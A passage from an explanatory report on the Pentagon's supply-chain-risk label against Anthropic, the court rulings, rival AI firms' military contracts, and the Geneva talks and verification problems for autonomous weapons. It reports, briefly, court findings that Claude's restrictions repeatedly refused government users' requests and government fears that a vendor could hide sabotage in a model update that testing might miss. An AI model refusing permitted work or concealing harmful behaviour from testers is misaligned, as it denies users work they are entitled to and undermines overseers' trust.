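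On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the finding, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth relied on two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. It sued in both on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence law from 2010 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
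| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | A similar list that includes "manipulate" |
| Court | Judge Lin, in San Francisco | Three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| First decision | 26 March: blocked the label and the wider bans | 8 April: left the label in force during the case |
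| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin's case also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which went much further than the label. Government lawyers conceded that no law gave Hegseth the power to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

Lin ruled that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, not open arguments about contract terms. She found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its records did not show that officials had considered milder measures, and its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it had relied on Michael instead. She also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and had violated its First Amendment right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism.

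Lin did not rule for Anthropic on everything. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had barely argued the point. She also did not make the Pentagon buy Claude, and both sides agreed that it could choose another supplier.

### Could the Pentagon test for sabotage?

Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. By the summer the government had dropped that claim and argued instead that the company could hide something harmful in a later version. Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version and the Pentagon decides when to install it.

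Testing is less likely to catch a fault the rarer it is. Suppose a new version wrongly refuses one military task in 1,000. If testers try 3,000 tasks chosen at random, they have a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of seeing at least one refusal. If it refuses one task in 100,000, the chance falls to about 3%. A fault that appears only in a kind of war nobody thought to simulate could escape any number of tests. So the government's lawyers had a point when they told Lin at a July hearing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't check them like hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

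But the same is true of every other company's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI. By the government's own account, Anthropic was different because the Pentagon no longer trusted it. Lin thought the government's behaviour undercut even this, citing news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model by April. The Pentagon might reply that using a model to find software flaws is less dangerous than relying on it in battle.

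### The appeals court's ruling and the dissent

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law broadly. A person can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was hostile. It was enough that the company shapes what Claude will and won't do each time it trains a new version. The Pentagon could not avoid this influence by keeping an old version, the majority wrote, because it can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

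*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the majority opinion, Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The case that came up before Lin involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas was more worried about similar failures on the battlefield, writing of models "shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

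The judges accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. They also held that any failure to give advance notice did no harm, since Anthropic later made its case to Hegseth, who rejected it on 3 June.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by President George H.W. Bush, dissented. She interpreted "manipulate" by the words around it, including "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She thought Congress never meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. At the hearing on 19 May, she had already called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular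 overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The courts' readings of the two laws need not conflict. The appeals majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. The courts differ on why the Pentagon acted. Lin stressed that Anthropic's two limits had been in place for two years while officials praised the company, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The appeals judges gave a simpler explanation: the Pentagon asked for a term it thought essential, and the company refused.

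The courts may have differed partly because they were considering different measures. Hegseth's ban on contractors would have cut Anthropic off from customers whose dealings with it were unrelated to the military, and it is very hard to explain except as punishment. Keeping Claude out of Pentagon systems looks more like a cautious buyer's decision. Even so, the Pentagon could have ended its own contract, and Amodei had offered to help it switch to another supplier. Government lawyers said that ending the contract would not have kept Claude out of other contractors' products. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned that concern in his memo and that ordinary purchasing rules seem able to deal with subcontractors.

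### Since September

The label under the 2018 law remains in force, so the military and its contractors can't use Claude in Pentagon systems. Lin's ruling removed the other label and the wider bans.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take it up, because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court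 could rehear the case without reversing the ruling. The losing side in each case can ask the Supreme Court to step in, so a final decision may take years.

### What other AI companies accepted

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI says the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause refers to the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require a person to approve each target, so it would presumably allow a weapon that had passed the senior review. If the Pentagon loosened its policy, the clause might loosen too, depending on how a court read the reference to the 2023 version.

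OpenAI also said that its models would run only in data centres, with its own safety systems, and that this would keep them out of autonomous weapons. The data-centre restriction rules out a model on board a drone, but it doesn't obviously rule out one that sends targets to drones over a radio link. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", according to a leaked memo that the government later used in court. OpenAI had just taken the Pentagon's business from Anthropic, but the two companies' terms do differ significantly. Anthropic wanted to rule out uses that the law permits, whereas OpenAI's clause on weapons mostly repeats limits that the Pentagon already has.

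Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard before Anthropic's deadline. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement on similar terms in the spring of 2026, eight years after Project Maven. The agreement reportedly came with a statement that Google's AI was not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, which gives Google much less to enforce than a prohibition would.

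### Who should set the limits?

The government argues that voters can remove a president who misuses AI in war, but can't remove the chief executive of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The appeals court majority similarly said that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

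A commander who uses software from ten suppliers can't be expected to remember ten lists of forbidden uses, especially under fire. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to phone the company for permission if it needed an exception. Anthropic said in evidence that it never sought a role in approving operations. If Michael's account is right, the offer was a poor one for an army, because an officer facing a missile attack has no time to call a supplier.

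Anthropic argues that a maker knows best what its product can't safely do. A crane manufacturer prints a maximum load on the crane, and few people would say this gives it a veto over the building site. Some philosophers of autonomous weapons also argue that a supplier shares some responsibility for deaths its product causes. And a supplier may not want to take part, for much the same reason that some investors refuse to fund weapons.

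The crane comparison fits the limit on weapons that choose their own targets better than the limit on surveillance. Whether Claude can tell a fighter from a farmer is a question about the product, and a careful buyer should want the maker's answer. Anthropic has no special authority to settle the political question of whether the government should be able to map Americans' private lives, though it is entitled to decline to help. Requiring only that uses be "lawful" also protects citizens least in surveillance, because the law is older than the technology.

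Apart from Hegseth's brief threat to use the Defense Production Act, neither side said that a company must sell to the Pentagon on any terms it demands, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could take its business elsewhere. The legal fight was about what else the government may do to a supplier that refuses. After the appeals court scheduled the case for argument, it received fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic, including one from former judges and another from employees of OpenAI and Google, and only one supporting the government, which Thayer wrote. The briefs supporting Anthropic did not persuade the court's majority.

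### Rules made by contract

Congress has passed no law specifying when a weapon may choose its own target, so much of the rule-making falls to whoever drafts the contracts. Contracts can be precise and quick to change, which suits a fast-moving technology, but their terms are usually private. The public learned what Anthropic had prohibited mainly because the negotiations broke down.

A supplier's limit also lasts only as long as the Pentagon needs that supplier. When Google left Project Maven, others did the work, and in 2026 OpenAI was ready to replace Anthropic within hours. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from and that none of them had raised such concerns. A refusal by one company therefore mostly changes who supplies the AI, unless its product is much better than the alternatives or the other companies refuse too. A refusal can still delay the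 Pentagon, which gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, suggesting that switching was not trivial.

The government can also use purchasing to control companies, and the Anthropic case is an unusually harsh example. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary channels but instead invoked a rarely used security law. Anthropic itself estimated that the measures, if left fully in force, would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers. The government pointed to the company's growth in the spring, but by then Lin's order had blocked most of the measures.

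Anthropic is large enough to afford fighting the government in two courts at once, but a drone start-up almost certainly isn't. In the earlier example, an investor who saw a 70% chance of the army's order expected $21 million back from a $10 million drone factory. If the founders insist that the army never use their drones to hunt people, and the investor thinks this halves the chance of an order, the expected return drops to $10.5 million, barely more than the factory costs. If the investor also fears a label that would scare off civil customers, the founders will probably have to choose between keeping their limit and getting the investment.

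TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) made the related argument that the government may not use national security findings to win disagreements over commercial terms. The industry's trade groups mostly represent companies that want military contracts, so their objection had little to do with pacifism. They feared that the government could do the same to any supplier. If the appeals ruling stands, suppliers may argue with the Pentagon less, but they may also tell it less about what their products can't do.

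Congress could pass a law specifying which decisions a person must make, rather than leaving the question to private negotiations. The law would apply to every supplier and every defence secretary, but not to other countries' armies.

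## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

A national law on autonomous weapons binds only that country's army, so many governments want a treaty. They have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014. At a conference that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend another two years drafting rules but postponed deciding whether the rules will be legally binding.

### 128 states with a veto each

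The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention itself contains few rules. Limits on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, are in separate protocols, and each member chooses which to join. The latest protocol, on explosives left behind after a war, dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

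The 128 members decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if nobody formally objects. Every member therefore has a veto, but the big weapons producers' vetoes matter most, because a treaty without those states would leave out the armies it is mainly about. The possibility of a veto also weakens drafts long before anyone uses one. If 100 states want to ban weapons that hunt people and one large producer does not, the 100 must either drop the ban or end up with no text, so they will probably drop it.

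A state that opposes new rules therefore has good reason to keep the talks in this forum. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the CCW was the best place for them and that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, according to a machine-generated transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. India and South Korea also warned against parallel talks.

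Members deciding by consensus can agree on rules that weapons-producing countries accept. In 1995 the members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. But armies lost little by giving up those lasers, and they expect much more from autonomous weapons.

### From expert meetings to an agreed text

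In 2013 the members agreed to hold informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons. Three meetings followed, and in 2016 a review conference replaced them with a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. The principles are not legally binding, and a government could endorse all eleven while developing a drone that finds and attacks people on its own.

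After the 2021 review conference failed to open negotiations, governments put forward rival plans. In 2022 the United States and five allies (Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom) proposed principles and good practices, which appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In 2023 fourteen states, mostly Latin American, proposed a binding protocol, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

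In November 2023 the members agreed on wording that both camps could accept. The expert group would write "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be (CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 2025). From 2024 the group worked on a single draft, the "rolling text", which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round.

Meanwhile the UN General Assembly kept voting for progress. No state has a veto there, but its resolutions are not binding. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour. In 2025 it asked the CCW to finish the draft "with a view to future negotiations", after 156 states had backed the request in committee. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in committee for a resolution asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Nine abstained,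 and the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

Those 163 states may not all want a treaty, because an "instrument" can be voluntary. Fewer were willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft. There were 42 in September 2025, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025), and more than 70 during the March 2026 session, when a group of African states joined, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count halfway through the November conference.

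The expert group adopted its text by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch had warned in March that technology might overtake the talks (bdnews24 (2026)). By Ukraine's own figures, its drone output had grown fivefold since 2024.

### Which weapons the text would ban

The text takes what diplomats call a two-tier approach. It bans autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulates the rest. The December 2025 version from the GGE on LAWS covers weapons that only damage objects, so the radar munition would count as an autonomous weapon despite the word "lethal" in the official name. Drones with terminal guidance, including many that governments are now buying in bulk, would probably fall outside the rules because a pilot selects the target.

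In den Bosch summarised the September text for the preparatory meeting. Its main provisions are:

- International humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with specific prohibitions and restrictions.
- People must exercise control and judgement so that attacks comply with the law.
- The users must be able to understand how a weapon will work and what effects to expect in the circumstances.
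- States must reduce risks at every stage from design to use.
- States must ensure responsibility and accountability.

Italy's delegate explained that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly". An officer who sets a search area and a time limit might therefore comply with the rule without seeing any target, much as under the Pentagon's directive. The text also treats human control as a way of obeying the law, which would not satisfy people who think a machine should never decide to kill.

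Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has proposed a wider ban that would cover all autonomous weapons that target people and any whose effects nobody can predict. The table shows how both approaches would apply to the two weapons discussed earlier. The first row is an interpretation of the September text, since governments would disagree about some cases.

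| | Radar munition over open desert | People-hunting drone in front-line trenches | The same drone in a village |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 text | Allowed with limits | Probably allowed with limits | Unlawful |
| ICRC proposal | Allowed with limits | Banned | Banned |

Most of what the September text forbids is already illegal. Attacking the village with such a drone, for example, would break existing law. A written rule could still help because governments interpret that law differently. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. A written rule would also give military lawyers a specific standard to check weapons against.

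The final text is weaker than earlier drafts. In January, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* recorded complaints that wording on predictability, traceability and reliability had been dropped. In August the ICRC (2026) urged states not to narrow the definition. Austria said a few delegations had then introduced major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. France listed subjects that still needed work, including the review of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission. The text was still a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

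### The review conference of November 2026

In October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed that members negotiate for 15 days in each of the next two years and finish a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted to move faster, with 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) lists them as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

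The conference opened on 16 November and was due to end on the 20th. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). They finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

The conference's member countries gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to write an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "elaborate", the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters (AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)).

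The loss of the word "protocol" probably matters more than the loss of "negotiate". In 2019, on a Russian proposal, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a binding treaty. That committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, whereas the Geneva group doesn't know whether its rules will be binding. Any government that dislikes the rules can now accept them on condition that they stay voluntary.

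According to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, the Swiss foreign ministry considered the mandate "a significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots called it watered down and said delay put civilians at risk. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing and said "the technology is racing ahead". The ICRC regretted that the members had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

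Any of the roughly 100 states that wanted a treaty could also have vetoed the compromise. Stop Killer Robots had urged them to reject any mandate without a specified outcome, and in September Panama had doubted the value of repeating the same discussions. But a veto would have risked ending the expert group and leaving no forum to develop the September text. These states lose time by accepting the compromise, but they can still start separate talks whenever they like.

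### Why some governments prefer voluntary rules

At the preparatory meeting, the United States said that the expert group had run out of time on how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It asked for several years of work, with legal and technical subgroups, and for governments to voluntarily share how they apply the law. Jurist reported that the United States favoured voluntary norms over an immediate treaty at the November conference.

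The first argument for this approach is that the laws of war already cover every weapon. A treaty might also define autonomy in a way that makes no sense five years later, and amending it would again take consensus. Governments can follow voluntary guidelines without waiting for parliaments to ratify anything, and some that would never sign a treaty might follow them.

The worry that definitions will become outdated is reasonable, but a protocol could state general duties and leave technical details to an annex that members update. A bigger problem is that a new government can drop voluntary rules. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution in 2023 and against the one in 2026.

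Russia goes further and sees no convincing argument for any new restrictions. It says autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians, human control is important, and each state should choose its own form of control. Israel voted against the October resolution and opposed binding rules in November.

China's position is harder to classify. It told the preparatory meeting that it supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate that everybody could accept. In a 2022 paper it proposed to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features: they are lethal, work without any human control, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, adding an off switch would make it acceptable, and China could support the ban without giving up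 any weapon it is likely to want.

### Treaties made without the producers

Supporters of a weapons ban have twice before given up on the CCW and written a treaty elsewhere. In 1996 its members tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them, so Canada invited willing governments to Ottawa to negotiate a ban. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, after CCW members failed to agree to negotiate a ban on them.

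| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate talks began | October 1996 | February 2007 |
| Treaty | Signed December 1997 | Text agreed May 2008 |
| Time taken | 14 months | 15 months |
| Members now | About 160 | More than 110 |
| Never joined | US, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | US, Russia, China, India, Israel |

Members of the mine treaty destroyed tens of millions of stored mines, and legal trade in mines almost ended. But Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and mines in 2024. Five countries near Russia have decided to leave the mine treaty.

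These treaties also affected companies in countries that never joined. Several European countries ban investment in makers of cluster munitions, and some large funds refuse to hold their shares. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and a political climate that made sales hard to approve. A treaty on autonomous weapons could put similar pressure on Helsing, which sells to European governments. It would affect Anduril less, because its main customer and most of its known investors are American.

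Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban this way. By the 1990s many armies thought they could manage without anti-personnel mines, but Ukraine is short of soldiers, so it is now testing drones that choose their own targets. A treaty that Ukraine and its neighbours refused to join would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons in Europe.

There are two other routes. Panama suggested looking at one of them, Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol. Of the more than 70 states ready to negotiate in August, 66 were members, one more than a majority requires, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). But states must adopt new protocols the same way they adopted the convention, by consensus, so any one state could probably still veto the protocol at the end.

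The other route is a vote in the General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could try the same with whatever the expert group finishes in 2028. But several large arms exporters, including the United States, voted for the Arms Trade Treaty, while some of the main producers of autonomous weapons would vote against these rules.

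### Do arms industries explain the positions?

In its account of the conference, AFP said that countries with the technology "are reluctant to have their hands tied". Comparing states' positions with what they make partly supports this.

| State | Position in 2026 | What it makes or buys |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against binding rules | The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its drone office |
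| Russia | Against any new restrictions | Uses attack drones that apparently choose targets |
| Israel | Against binding rules | Makes the Harpy radar munition |
| China | Open to rules that it accepts | Makes most of the world's small civil drones |
| France | Open to negotiations | One of the largest arms exporters |
| Belarus | Voted against the October resolution | Small arms industry |
| Austria | Wants a binding protocol quickly | Small arms industry |

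The first three fit the industrial explanation well, as does Austria, but France and Belarus do not. France has a lot to sell but would accept a mandate to negotiate, though it did not insist on one. Belarus has little to protect except its alliance with Russia.

The change in the American vote also suggests a cause other than industry. American companies were already developing these weapons in 2023, when the United States voted in favour, and the administration changed in January 2025. However, investment in weapons start-ups rose steeply over the same years, so the influence of industry is hard to separate from that of the new administration.

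Fear of war may explain opposition to limits on autonomous weapons better than manufacturers' influence does. Poland, Finland and the Baltic states had no landmine manufacturers to protect when they decided to leave the mine treaty. A threatened country is likely both to spend heavily on drones and to resist limits on them, so spending and opposition would go together even if manufacturers had no influence. Industry probably matters most where companies depend on exports, as in Israel. To show influence directly, researchers would need evidence such as lobbying records or the instructions ministries send to their delegates.

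Public opinion doesn't seem to explain governments' positions. Løvold reported that 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty on AI weapons in an October survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. At the preparatory meeting, the British government asked only for a new mandate that could "command broad support".

### Checking a weapon that an update can change

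Even under a binding protocol, it would be hard to tell whether an army was obeying the rules. Members of the mine treaty declare their stockpiles and destroy them. That method would not work for drones, since a software update alone may allow a drone that steers itself through the final approach to a target chosen by a person to start choosing its own targets.

Suppose inspectors pick 300 of an army's 20,000 drones at random and read their software. If the army has put target-selecting software on 1% of the drones, the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the army could install the software after the inspectors leave. The army would also be reluctant to show them the code, since an enemy who knew how the drone recognised tanks could work out how to hide them.

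A more realistic method is for each government to review its own updates. The United States and France both said this question was unsettled. Armies at war would ignore a rule that required a full legal review of every update, because their engineers change drone software constantly. A workable rule might require a new review only when an update adds a type of target or removes a step at which a person has to act. Adding "person" to a target list that contained only vehicles would then require a review, but correcting how a drone handles wind would not.

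Retraining falls between these cases. An update that trains the software to recognise tanks in snow leaves the target list unchanged, but it may make the software mistake more tractors for tanks. The rule would therefore also need a limit on errors and a test after each retraining. Other governments would still have to trust the army's own reviewers.

Records could make that trust easier to check:

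1. When the reviewers approve a version of the software, they compute a short code from it, called a hash. Changing a single character of the software changes the hash.
2. Each drone sends the hash of its software to the operator before an attack, and the army stores it with the operator's commands.
3. After a suspicious attack, investigators compare the stored hash with the approved one and check whether a person chose the target.

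An army could still cheat by altering its records, refusing to release them, or using software written to report the wrong hash. A jammed drone may be unable to send anything.

Investigators can also examine wrecks, as Ukrainian specialists did after the Zaporizhzhia attack. An army could cheaply encrypt a drone's memory and add a dummy antenna. But an army that uses such drones by the thousand will lose some intact, and its own soldiers may talk.

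The ban on blinding lasers has largely held without inspectors, probably because armies gain so little from breaking it. They would gain much more from breaking a ban on all autonomous weapons, especially where jamming cuts remote pilots off from their weapons. A ban limited to weapons that select people would be more likely to hold under weak checks, because armies would give up less. They could still use autonomous weapons against radars and vehicles, and pilots could still choose human targets.
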